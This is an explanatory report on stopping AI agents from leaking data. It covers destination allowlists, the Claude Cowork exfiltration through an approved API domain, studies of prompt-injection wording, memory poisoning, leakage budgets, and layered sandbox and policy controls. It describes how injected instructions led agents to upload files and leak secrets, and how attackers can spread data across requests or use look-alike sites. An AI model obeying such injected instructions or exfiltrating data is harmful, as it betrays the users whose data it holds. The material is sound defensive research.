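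Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine tended to break the software they relied on. Some could not work inside it at all, because they needed to communicate with other programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

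The virtual machine still limits which files and network locations the agent's code can reach. A malicious script can read or damage the workspace but can't open the user's other files. The user's credentials stay in the keychain, and the machine holds only a temporary token with limited permissions, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's login. For these reasons, Anthropic judges that moving the loop had little effect on security.

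That judgement is reasonable for code the agent runs, but moving the local MCP servers made a bigger difference to leaks. An MCP mail server on the host can send text from the workspace without going through the virtual machine's network controls. Anthropic routes Cowork's tool calls through proxies that apply file and network rules, so protection against leaks through these tools now depends on those proxies and on which servers the administrator has allowed.

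## Filtering outbound traffic by destination

A sandbox that holds private data also needs an egress filter. In the simplest design, a proxy blocks any request whose destination isn't on an allowlist and records each decision.

### How the proxy decides

Microsoft Azure's *Control egress* explains how to set up such a filter for a cloud sandbox. The administrator sets the default action to "Deny", which blocks every request that no rule allows, and then adds rules that allow the few sites the agent's work requires. When code in the sandbox tries to reach a site, the proxy checks the rules in order and applies the first match. The log lists the site, the time and the decision, so the administrator can see whether the filter has blocked a site the agent needs.

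Each rule names a site, either exactly or with a wildcard such as `*.github.com`, which covers api.github.com. A rule can also specify a path (the part of a web address after the site's name) and a method (whether the request fetches or sends something).

The order of the rules matters. If the clinic wants its agent to file tickets but not use the ticket system's export page, the rule that blocks that page must come before the rule that allows the rest of the site. Otherwise, the proxy would allow the export request before reaching the rule that blocks it.

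Azure also supports the reverse, where the proxy allows every site except those on a list. This does little to stop a deliberate leak, since an attacker can choose an unlisted site.

Most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy has to decrypt a request before it can check the path or method. Azure offers three levels of inspection:

| Inspection | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| Full | Enforces all the rules, and blocks traffic that isn't web traffic, apart from Azure's own look-up of site names |
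| Partial | Alters requests to selected sites, but can't enforce rules that deny traffic |
| None | Nothing, because traffic bypasses it |

The "Deny" default therefore works only with full inspection, and the allowlist blocks nothing if an administrator leaves inspection off.

### Audit mode and enforced mode

In September 2026, Microsoft published *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026), a guide to outbound policies for Foundry, its service for building and hosting agents. The guide uses the example of an agent that processes invoices and needs to reach two services, one to look up vendors and one to check payment records. But an invoice might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a software library inside the agent might contact a site the developer didn't expect.

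A list of approved tools doesn't prevent either problem. A check in one part of the agent's code also fails to prevent them, because it covers only the requests that pass through that part. Imam attaches the policy to the agent's definition in Foundry, where a reviewer can read it separately from the code. The policy allows two exact site names and denies all others. Imam recommends starting with exact names because a reviewer doesn't have to work out which sites they cover, as they would with a broad wildcard.

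The policy can run in Audit or Enforced mode. In Audit mode, developers observe the agent's calls and compare them with the list, so they can find a site they forgot before its absence breaks the agent's work. The filter offers no protection in this mode, which is a good reason to run the audit in a test environment, as Imam does. In Enforced mode, Foundry denies calls to any destination not on the list.

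Audit mode is easy to mistake for enforcement. Imam's sample policy sets the default action to "Deny" but the network mode to "Audit", so someone who reads only the default action might think the agent is already confined. Once enforcement is on, Imam advises making one call that should succeed and one that should fail. This test is useful because an agent could do its job normally even if the filter didn't work.

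Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* describes a similar sequence. Administrators send an agent's outbound requests through a central proxy, write policies for the MCP servers and other services the agent may reach, and then switch to enforcing them.

Foundry's filter was still a preview when Imam wrote about it, and Microsoft didn't intend it for production use. Foundry also allows the connections the platform itself needs, even if the policy denies everything else. Administrators should check such exceptions carefully, because data can leave through them too.

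### Which agents filter their traffic

Many agents have no destination filter. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents in May 2026. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer. IronClaw is a similar agent focused on security, and Nanobot is a similar agent with very little code. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

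The researchers reviewed each agent's protections and then attacked it. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine and recorded its actions with a monitor in the operating system, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. They made up to three attempts at each attack and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. Two of the attacks tested control over outbound traffic. In one, the researchers tried to make the agent fetch an arbitrary web address, and in the other, they tried to make it message people it had no authority to contact.

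| Agent | Network filtering | Fetching an arbitrary address | Sending unauthorised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| IronClaw | Partial | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Nanobot | None | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| NemoClaw | Full | Blocked | Attack succeeded |

IronClaw's allowlist of web addresses applies to tools that run in its own sandbox, but tools on an MCP server run outside that sandbox. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker can get around a restricted channel by using an unrestricted one. They recommend applying the same controls to web browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and add-on programs.

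NemoClaw's filter is much more detailed. According to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026), it blocks everything by default, and each rule can specify the site, the port (a numbered channel on the receiving computer), the method, the path and the program making the request. The filter checks the program's identity with a digital fingerprint of its file. An administrator could therefore let a code-management program reach a code host but block a script from reaching the same site.

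Even this filter didn't stop the unauthorised messages. The agent needs the messaging service to reach its own user, and the same service delivers messages to everyone else. A network-level filter can identify the service, but usually not the account that will receive a message. Restricting messages by recipient requires a filter at the application level, such as a list of accounts the agent may contact. Pirch and colleagues rate NemoClaw's network filtering as fully implemented, but the message test suggests that the rating holds only at the network level.

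The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever possible, so the results indicate the protection a typical user would have had in May 2026. An expert user might have blocked more. The tests showed that each attack could work but did not measure how often it would.

### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Claude Cowork had a destination filter from the start, and it worked as designed. By default, it allowed outbound web traffic only to a specific list of domains. The list included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork can't function without calling Anthropic's models. Customers who build their own software on those models use the same address.

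*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the problem on 14 January and credited the security company Prompt Armor with discovering it. According to Anthropic's later account, a malicious file in the user's workspace folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, reading other files in the folder and uploading them through Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

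The sandbox limited the loss to files in the workspace, but the filter failed because it checked the domain and not the account. Everyone who uses Anthropic's API sends requests to the same domain, and the key in the request determines whose account receives the files. A rule that also checked the path wouldn't have distinguished the user's account from the attacker's, because the upload address is the same for both. Such a rule could have blocked all uploads, but only if Cowork didn't need them.

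### What an allowlist entry permits

After the leak, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function available at that domain. Allowing Cowork to call Anthropic's models had also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a set of places Cowork could safely contact.

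A developer might add a code host to the list of allowed sites so that an agent can download software, but people also use code hosts to publish files. Allowing only requests that fetch data blocks the most obvious way to upload, but such a request can still carry information in its address, as a web search does. When deciding whether to allow a site, an administrator needs to consider what strangers can do with an account there, as well as whether the site's owner is trustworthy.

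Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API. The new proxy forwards only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key even though the request is addressed to Anthropic's API. It also blocks certain request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The new proxy sits inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from a request by any other customer's software, and an attacker's key is valid to them. A request can be identified as coming from a Cowork session, and so as one that should carry that session's token, only inside the virtual machine.

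An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could probably interfere with a proxy inside it more easily than with one on the host. Of the six main mechanisms that isolate Cowork, Anthropic enforces two from outside the machine's kernel, and those two would survive such a takeover. The other four operate inside the machine.

The fix also relies on Anthropic issuing the token and running the service that accepts it. For other companies' services, an organisation could do something similar with a host mediator that adds the organisation's own key to each request, as long as the mediator rejects any key the request already contains. Either method ensures that data goes to the right account, but people who shouldn't see the data may still be able to read that account.

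Logs are a poor way to catch leaks through an approved domain. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call. A log of blocked requests can reveal that an agent tried to reach an unapproved site, but the Cowork upload would have appeared among the allowed requests, alongside the product's normal traffic.

Filters can also have technical flaws. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a weakness researchers had found in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product, could let agents send data outside approved networks.

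### Why the filter doesn't need to recognise an attack

A destination filter is still useful because it blocks an unlisted address whatever led the agent to request it. Models have become good at resisting prompt injection, but not perfect. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and about 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

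In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied how much a model's resistance depends on the attacker's wording. They gave an agent a secret token, told it to send the token only to one trusted site, and asked it to summarise a web page. The token was fake, and the tool for sending data only recorded the model's requests, so nothing could really leak. The agent took a single step, in which it could either send data or finish with a reply.

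Each trial compared a clean page with a page containing the attacker's text. Rahman and Kim counted a success only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the other. They tried ten kinds of attack, most worded fairly openly, and then wrote seven new versions of one of them. Some made the leak look like a routine technical step, and others made the attacker's site look like the trusted one. The right-hand column below combines these seven with the original wording.

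| Model | Ten kinds of attack | One attack and its seven rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

With GPT-4o, two of the rewordings worked every time and two others never did. Even among five paraphrases of one successful version, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picked three of those paraphrases at random would have had about a 96% chance of including one that worked.

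The exact percentages are unreliable, since GPT-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials in one run and 51 of 160 in another with the same settings. The models were also old or small by 2026 standards, and the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 trials with similar attacks. Rahman and Kim couldn't tell which part of the product prevented the leaks. The study is better evidence that a model can refuse one wording and obey another than of how often current agents leak.

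Better instructions helped, but not reliably. In the run with 51 leaks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 31.9% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers listed forbidden ways of passing on the token and told the agent not to transmit it "in any form". With the list but without that phrase, it was 48.8%. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SecAlign, a published defence against prompt injection, still leaked in 32.5% of trials with the reworded attacks.

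Rahman and Kim also built a guard outside the model. It blocks requests that contain the secret unless they are going to the trusted site, and it removes the secret from replies to the user. With the guard on, the leakage rate for these attacks was zero for all six models.

That zero follows mostly from how Rahman and Kim defined a leak, as they acknowledge. They counted a leak when the secret went to an untrusted site or appeared in a reply, and the guard prevents exactly those two things. They ran 720 new trials to confirm that models did attempt the leaks and that the guard caught them, but these covered only four of the twelve combinations of model and attack set, and the results for the other eight follow from the definition.

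We can learn little from the low rate of false alarms, for a similar reason. The token was a string that never appeared in ordinary text, and the agent's task never required sending it anywhere. A real company might need to send a customer's address to a delivery firm but not to an advertiser, and the study didn't test a guard on such cases.

A plain allowlist is simpler than this guard because it blocks every request to an unlisted site without looking for the secret. The guard has to recognise the secret in the outgoing text, so an attacker may be able to get past it by disguising the secret. The allowlist succeeds by definition, since an attacker whose site isn't listed can't receive a direct request. The experiment does add evidence that relying on the model to refuse instead can fail because of a change in wording.

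The look-alike sites are the clearest example. GPT-4o sent the token to one of them in 40% of trials and to another in 70%, and in one case it described the attacker's site as the trusted one. Checking the full site name against exact entries on a list would prevent that mistake, although a carelessly written wildcard might allow it.

An allowlist works best when an agent needs only a few destinations. The clinic's agent may need only the ticket system and an insurer's website, so the clinic can block everything else without interrupting work. An agent that compares suppliers across the web needs far more sites, and an allowlist would either block many of them or grow so long that it offered little protection. Rahman and Kim didn't measure how often real work fits a short list. For agents with many possible destinations, a filter needs more information, such as what the agent has read during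 the run.

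## Filtering outbound data by what the run has read and sent

A destination filter applies the same rule to every request in a run. If the clinic's ticket system is on the allowlist, the filter lets a ticket through whether the agent has read only the published opening hours or a patient's whole record. A per-trajectory egress filter also checks what the agent has read and sent so far, so it might allow a ticket in one run and block an identical ticket in another.

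The term covers several published designs rather than one standard method. Context labels are a simple form of run history, since they record the sensitivity of what the agent has read, and other designs record more detail.

### What the filter remembers

The filter starts each run with an empty record and updates it as the agent reads and sends data. Depending on the design, the record may include:

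- the sensitive items the agent has read, such as a patient's name and symptom
- the data it has already disclosed
- who received each disclosure
- how much more it may disclose before the run ends

Suppose the clinic's agent has sent an outside billing company a patient's district and is about to send the same company the patient's date of birth. The two facts together might identify the patient, even though neither does alone. The filter can account for this only if it keeps a record of the earlier message and who received it.

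### Why small disclosures add up

Limiting how much data an agent can send in each request doesn't limit the total it sends. Suppose an outside company wants to know which of the clinic's 1,024 patients made a complaint, and the agent answers the company's questions. Assume that the patients are spread evenly over 8 age groups, 16 districts and 8 appointment times, and that these facts are unrelated.

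The amount disclosed can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of patients who fit the description. Learning the age group discloses 3 bits because it halves the number three times, from 1,024 to 128.

| Message reveals | Bits in this message | Total bits so far | Patients who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 3 | 3 | 128 |
| District | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Appointment time | 3 | 10 | 1 |

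A filter that allows up to 4 bits per message passes all three, and the company can then identify the patient. A filter that allows 6 bits for the whole run passes the age group but blocks the district, because the total would be 3 + 4 = 7 bits. It then passes the appointment time, which brings the total to 3 + 3 = 6 bits and leaves sixteen patients who fit the description.

### Leaks that single requests don't show

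In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how visible a leak is at different points in a run. They ran an agent 480 times with a web page designed to make it leak private data. In 423 of those runs (88.1%), the agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server. It sent none in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95.0% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the leak, so someone who reviewed only the answers would have missed it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reports that checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations in AgentLeak, an earlier benchmark.

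Checking individual requests worked much better, but only when the private data left all at once. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of the 240 runs where the attack aimed to send the data in a single request, and in 26.3% of the 240 runs where the attack spread it over several.

Part of this fall came from failed attacks, because spreading the data also made the agent's job harder. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 99% of the single-request runs and 77% of the others. Among the runs in which it did, the first request contained sensitive data in about 97% of the single-request runs and 34% of the others. The fall is still large, so a filter that judges each request separately is weak against attacks that spread the data.

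The absolute rates are weak evidence about current products, because Lan and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with the private data directly in its context and minimal standing instructions. They also tested two filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests, but only on attacks that used a single request. Neither filter let a leak through. They recommend linking the requests in a session and limiting how many an agent can make, but they didn't test either measure.

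### A budget for what an observer can learn

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, propose a filter that limits how much an observer could learn about a secret over a whole run. They measure leakage by how much the data improves the observer's best guess:

leakage = log₂(chance that the best guess is right after seeing the data ÷ chance before)

One bit doubles the observer's chance of being right, and 4 bits multiply it by 16. In the clinic example, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the right patient. After 6 bits, the chance is 1 in 16.

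OCELOT checks data before it goes to an outside service or to the company that hosts the agent's model. A separate language model, running on the user's side, marks the sensitive parts and proposes whether to leave each one unchanged, make it less precise, replace it with standard wording, mask it or remove it.

Ordinary software then checks the proposal and works out its cost:

cost = μ × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

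Each *c* is the cost in bits of one sensitive part, which depends on the type of fact and how the proposal treats it. The weight μ depends on the recipient. Xie and Li's illustrative weights are 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for one that might keep the data, and 4 for one that might be hostile. The software allows the release only if the run's total stays within the budget *B*:

cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₖ ≤ B

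In their example, a user asks an agent to find and buy a flight. The fare search contains no sensitive data, so it uses none of the 4.0-bit budget. To issue the ticket, the airline needs the passenger's legal name, which counts as 1.2 bits, and date of birth, which counts as 1.4. The airline's weight is 1, so the release uses 2.6 bits and fits within the budget. Sending the same two facts to the fare-search company, which has a weight of 2, would use 5.2 bits and exceed the budget.

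When a release would exceed the budget, the software tries less revealing versions. A less revealing version won't work for the airline, which needs the exact name and date of birth. If no version fits the budget and still serves the task, the software blocks the release or asks the user.

The model that marks sensitive data may make mistakes, or an injection may mislead it. To limit the damage, the software uses its own rules to detect certain kinds of data. If it finds a sensitive part that the model left unmarked, it assigns that part the highest applicable cost and normally permits only masking or removal. Microsoft's Agent Framework does the opposite by default and treats unlabelled results as public.

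### How far the budget can be trusted

Xie and Li claim that OCELOT's recorded costs never add up to more than its budget. This holds however badly the language model performs, because the software refuses any release that would take the total over the limit. They found no overruns in 22,585 runs.

The other claim is that an observer's real gain also stays within the budget. This depends on whether the costs are high enough. To set them, Xie and Li had language models try to infer secrets from data treated in each of the five ways, then chose a cost for each that should cover at least 95% of cases.

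They checked the leakage estimates with two stronger models that they hadn't used to set them. The real leakage was within the estimate in 92.1% of cases, and in 95.3% after the software added its safety margin. The estimates that were too low were off by an average of 0.06 bits. These errors were small in these tests, but a better guesser might learn more.

Adding the scores of individual facts can also understate how much the facts reveal together. OCELOT assigns a joint score to pairs of facts that its designers have identified as related. It assumes that other facts reveal no more together than they do separately.

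The table compares OCELOT with other systems. The leakage and task success figures come from Xie and Li's own benchmark of 500 runs, which average 14 steps. The leakage figures leave out data sent to services the task required, such as the airline.

| System | Leakage (bits) | Tasks completed | Runs over 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules in place of its language model | 1.07 | 81.9% | 0.0% |
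| Monitor that estimates leakage but blocks nothing | 2.84 | 89.8% | 52.6% |
| The same monitor with a run budget | 1.42 | 78.4% | 7.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 | 80.5% | 16.4% |

Adding a run budget to the monitor prevented most overruns but lowered task success by 11.4 percentage points, because the monitor could only send a fact in full or block it. OCELOT did better on both measures because it could also send a less precise version. A budget is therefore much more useful when the filter has a better alternative to blocking.

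Counting leakage per run rather than per release made more difference as tasks got longer. In a test of up to 50 steps, total leakage through filters that judged each release separately rose above 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. OCELOT's leakage levelled off at about 1 bit because it sent each necessary fact once, in the least revealing usable form, and repeating a fact gave the observer no new information.

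A shared budget also helps when recipients pool what they know. An observer guessed the secret correctly in 1.2% of cases with one recipient and in 11.9% with eight working together. The other systems tested leaked more with only four recipients, at 12.4% for CaMeL and 33.6% to 71.5% for the rest.

Xie and Li built their benchmark from the same rules that OCELOT enforces, which gives OCELOT an advantage. They therefore also tested it on 200 runs with tasks written by people and labels from independent annotators. Its leakage rose to 0.61 bits and its task success fell to 85.4%, but it still had the best result on both measures. OCELOT added 18.3% to the running time.

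Someone has to write the rules for each type of task, including which facts each kind of recipient needs. The budget also covers only one task at a time. Ten tasks that each disclose 3 bits about the same patient could together reveal far more than any one of them, and a record that restarts with each run wouldn't show this. OCELOT does count data that an agent saves to memory for later use against the budget, at the highest weight its rules allow.

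### Checking where data came from and who authorised the call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses run history without a leakage budget. The system tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call immediately before it takes effect.

An outbound filter checks a message after the agent has written it because earlier reviews can miss the relevant evidence. Suppose an add-on for an agent contains code that sends an email and written instructions for composing it. The instructions might tell the agent to fill in a harmless template or, in a malicious version, to include a password. The code is the same in both versions, so reviewing it can't distinguish them. The filter can examine the finished text, the recipient, the data the agent has read and the user's original request.

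Li and colleagues measure their system against a strict standard called noninterference. It requires that changing a secret makes almost no difference to what leaves the agent's environment. In simplified notation, for every context *c* and every pair of possible secrets *s₀* and *s₁*:

d(E(c, s₀), E(c, s₁)) ≤ δ

Here *E*(*c*, *s*) is the probability distribution of everything that leaves, in order, when the agent works in context *c* with secret *s* and the filter is on. The function *d* measures the distance between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no outcome in common. The limit δ is the largest distance the standard allows.

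An agent that picks a diabetes or asthma leaflet to match the patient's diagnosis fails the standard for any δ below 1, because changing the diagnosis always changes the leaflet. The standard also covers paraphrases and secrets spread over many messages, because it compares everything that leaves during the run.

PACE doesn't meet this standard, and Li and colleagues don't claim it does. A finite number of test runs can't show what would happen in every context an attacker might create. A visible refusal can also leak information, because an observer may be able to infer why the agent stopped.

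Instead, PACE makes two narrower checks. The path check uses a graph of the run, which links data to the calls that used it. If the pending call would have an unsafe effect, PACE looks for routes to that effect from protected or untrusted data. It can't undo earlier calls, so it has to cut every such route by changing or blocking the pending one. In practice, it nearly always blocks the call.

The effect check compares what the call would do with what the user authorised. PACE derives permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so text on a web page can't create or widen them. The check has nine conditions, including ones on the operation, the confidentiality of the data and whether the permission is still current.

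In the clinic, the path check could find a route from the patient's record to the text of the IT ticket. The effect check would examine whether the receptionist's request covered such a ticket. The system needs both checks because a path shows only that private data might reach the IT desk, and sometimes the user wants it to.

### The certified and tested versions of PACE

Li and colleagues describe two configurations of PACE. In the certified one, PACE-C, the final action must keep every unsafe route cut. If PACE changes the call to meet this requirement, it repeats the effect check on the changed call.

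All the experiments used PACE-P, which is more permissive than PACE. It can restore a call that the path check blocked, as long as the effect check accepts it. It can also make certain predefined repairs to a call without rechecking the result, and it lets some low-impact calls through early. The proof that PACE separates protected data from unsafe effects covers a PACE-P call only if the final action still meets the proof's conditions, and restoring a blocked call can violate those conditions.

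The benchmark results therefore apply only to PACE-P, not to the version with the stronger guarantee. Li and colleagues tested PACE-P on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of the 79 combinations of model and attack type, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than another defence in three.

On AgentDojo, PACE-P stopped most attacks and interfered little with the agent's work. The attack figures below are for the most successful type of attack on each model.

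| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PACE-P | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PACE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

PACE-P was weaker on a version of the InjecAgent benchmark with reinforced attacks, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. Li and colleagues also ran a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence. These attacks succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE-P. With so few targets, a true success rate with PACE-P as high as 11.4% would be compatible with that result.

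A separate test of the components suggests that checking authority (the effect check) matters more for keeping an agent useful than checking history (the path check). On a sample of AgentDojo cases with Qwen, either check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero. The agent completed 76.8% of tasks with no defence, 67.2% with the full system, 64.6% with only the effect check and 13.6% with only the path check.

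Several partial versions matched the full system on security, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent needs every part. On a sample of AgentDyn tasks, the full system cut task completion from 66.7% to 33.3%. The attack figures also include attacks other than data leaks.

### Data the filter fails to recognise

A record of the run helps only if the filter can detect sensitive data in outgoing text. PACE searches that text for protected values and several encoded forms of them. It doesn't reliably catch a paraphrase, a translation or a secret spread over several messages. The effect check may still block these messages if the user never authorised contact with the recipient. Unlike OCELOT, PACE doesn't add up small disclosures.

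Ogundoyin and Ikram measured the same problem in teams of agents that share work. An agent that the user approved to receive a fact may pass it to another agent during ordinary coordination. In 485 scenarios with no attacker, as the team grew, the share of disclosures that reached the added agents rose from zero to as much as 52.2%, depending on the team's arrangement.

The RECONS filter looks for sensitive data in a message, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and alters the data only if the recipient isn't. The comparison below includes a filter that removes all the sensitive data it detects, whoever the recipient is.

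| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Removes all detected sensitive data | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient allowed far more legitimate sharing with almost no extra leakage. But more than a quarter of the unauthorised disclosures remained, and in 95.5% of those cases the filter hadn't detected the sensitive data. In most of the others, it couldn't tell who the recipient was. Better rules about recipients wouldn't stop the undetected data from leaking because, as Ogundoyin and Ikram point out, any filter using the same detector would miss it too.

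OCELOT reduces this problem by treating data as sensitive when in doubt. When Xie and Li turned off its worst-case assumption for unmarked data, leakage rose from 0.31 to 2.18 bits and 14.3% of runs went over budget.

### When run history helps

A filter that already checks every recipient may gain little from also checking the run's history. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) studied attacks that plant a false instruction in an agent's long-term memory. In a later session, the agent looks up the instruction and emails data to the attacker.

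Leong tested a rule that raises an alarm if the agent reads from memory before it sends an email. The rule used only the names and order of the tool calls, not the message or its recipient. In 2,520 attacked runs with nine models, it caught 97.9% of the successful attacks.

But harmless runs often follow the same pattern, such as when an agent looks up a deadline and then emails it to the team. Leong tested a fuller version of the detector on 4,360 harmless runs. It flagged all 1,713 in which the agent read from memory before sending and none of the other 2,647. The false alarm rate was 24.7% when reading from memory was optional and 57.6% when it was required. If one run in 100 were an attack, only about one alarm in 26 would be real, even at the lower rate.

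In that test, every harmless email went to a colleague, while the attacks sent data outside the organisation. Checking for outside recipients therefore separated the two perfectly, so also using the run's history could not improve the result.

This result depended on the choice of tasks, as Leong showed in a follow-up with 200 harmless tasks that required an email to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of these emails, and the recipient check necessarily flagged all of them because they went outside the organisation. Such a check would also flag a company's ordinary outside correspondence.

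Requiring both warning signs, an outside recipient and an earlier memory lookup, reduced false alarms from 129 to 58, but the filter would still have interrupted 45% of legitimate outside emails. Leong had recommended combining the two checks and withdrew that advice after this test.

Used this way, history can only remove alarms, because the recipient check has already flagged every message that leaves the organisation. It can also remove correct alarms. With GPT-4.1, Leong's detector caught all 39 successful attacks when the agent looked up its memory through a visible tool call, but none of 57 when the surrounding software inserted the stored text automatically.

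The detector in Leong's study recorded only the order of tool calls, so it couldn't distinguish an agent that looked up a meeting time from one that looked up an attacker's address. The findings therefore aren't evidence against using run history in general. OCELOT and PACE have more information to use because they also track the data itself.

Even a thin record can give an early warning. In a small test with 20 attacked runs per model, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash triggered the alarm every time but sent nothing to the attacker. In another test, with different software around the model, attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 10 of 60 runs. An alarm could therefore help an administrator find a planted instruction before an agent obeys it, though many alarms would be false. A reviewer with too many flagged emails could also use a run's history to decide which to read first.

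A run's history is most useful for blocking leaks when the destination alone isn't enough to decide whether a message is allowed. For example, the clinic's IT desk may receive tickets but not a patient's symptom. History is also necessary when an approved recipient may have any one of several facts but not all of them, because no single message breaks that rule.

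## What happens when the controls are combined

Combining controls helps less when they miss the same leaks, as they often do. Suppose the clinic's agent has a policy engine, a sandbox and an egress filter, and each misses one leak in ten. If their misses were independent, only one leak in a thousand would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if none of them checks the text of a ticket, all three will miss a symptom mentioned there, and so will any added layer that doesn't check the text.

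Combining controls can also change the route that data takes. An agent in a sandbox with no network can't file tickets, so the clinic might have a host mediator send them from outside the sandbox. Any sensitive data the agent writes in a ticket would then leave through the mediator.

### An agent that uploads a status report

Singh and Srinivasa built an experiment around this problem. In its central example, a coding agent must prepare a status report and upload it to an approved service. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's documents telling the agent to send a secret settings file to the same service. The agent is allowed to read that file, since ordinary work can require it, but is not allowed to send the secret to anyone.

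They compared five configurations:

1. neither control
2. a policy engine that checks file paths, commands and destinations, but not the contents of a request
3. a sandbox with no network access and with write protection on certain files
4. both controls, with a host mediator that sends any request the policy engine approves
5. the same combination, with a content check that blocks any request containing a complete line from the secret file

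The smaller set of tests had seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones. Singh and Srinivasa ran each task twice in every configuration, which made 110 runs. The larger set had 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, which made 300 runs.

To find out what the agent had done, the researchers set up two receivers on the local machine, one approved and one unapproved, and put a new made-up secret in each run. Afterwards, they searched the received requests for the secret and compared the project's files with their earlier state. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either receiver, the agent contacted the unapproved one, or a protected file was new or changed. They did not use the controls' own logs for this count.

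| Configuration | Harmful attack runs (smaller set) | Ordinary tasks completed (smaller set) | Harmful attack runs (larger set) | Ordinary tasks completed (larger set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Policy engine | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
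| Both, with mediator and content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With only the sandbox in place, the agent caused no observed harm, but it failed every ordinary task that required an upload and completed all the others. A quarter of the ordinary tasks in the smaller set and half in the larger one required uploads, so the completion rates were 75% and 50%. Far fewer tasks would fail in an organisation whose agents rarely need the network.

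The mediator restored all the uploads but also delivered secrets. In the smaller set, combining both controls did no better than the policy engine alone, because both harmful runs sent the secret to the approved service. In the larger set, the policy engine alone allowed four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and the mediator prevented both file changes, because the sandbox still controlled access to the files. All four disclosures still occurred, because the mediator's requests never passed through the sandbox.

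These numbers show that the failure can happen, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks themselves and used one small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Their attacks didn't adapt to the controls. Half of the attack runs in the smaller set did no harm even without controls, so the absence of harm with the sandbox doesn't mean that it stopped all 14 attacks. The software around the model also refused some calls before they reached the sandbox, so the sandbox boundary may not account for the whole result.

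### Approving a destination and approving a message

Singh and Srinivasa conclude that permission to contact a destination doesn't include permission to send it any particular data. Anthropic's Cowork leak involved a similar mistake, but the data went to the wrong account at an approved address. In the status-report experiment, the data went to exactly the service the policy named, so checking the account as well wouldn't have helped.

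The mediator therefore needs its own rule about content. The content check in the fifth configuration stopped both disclosures in the smaller set without blocking any ordinary uploads, but it missed some altered forms of the secret. Its two failures in the larger set came from one task that the agent ran twice.

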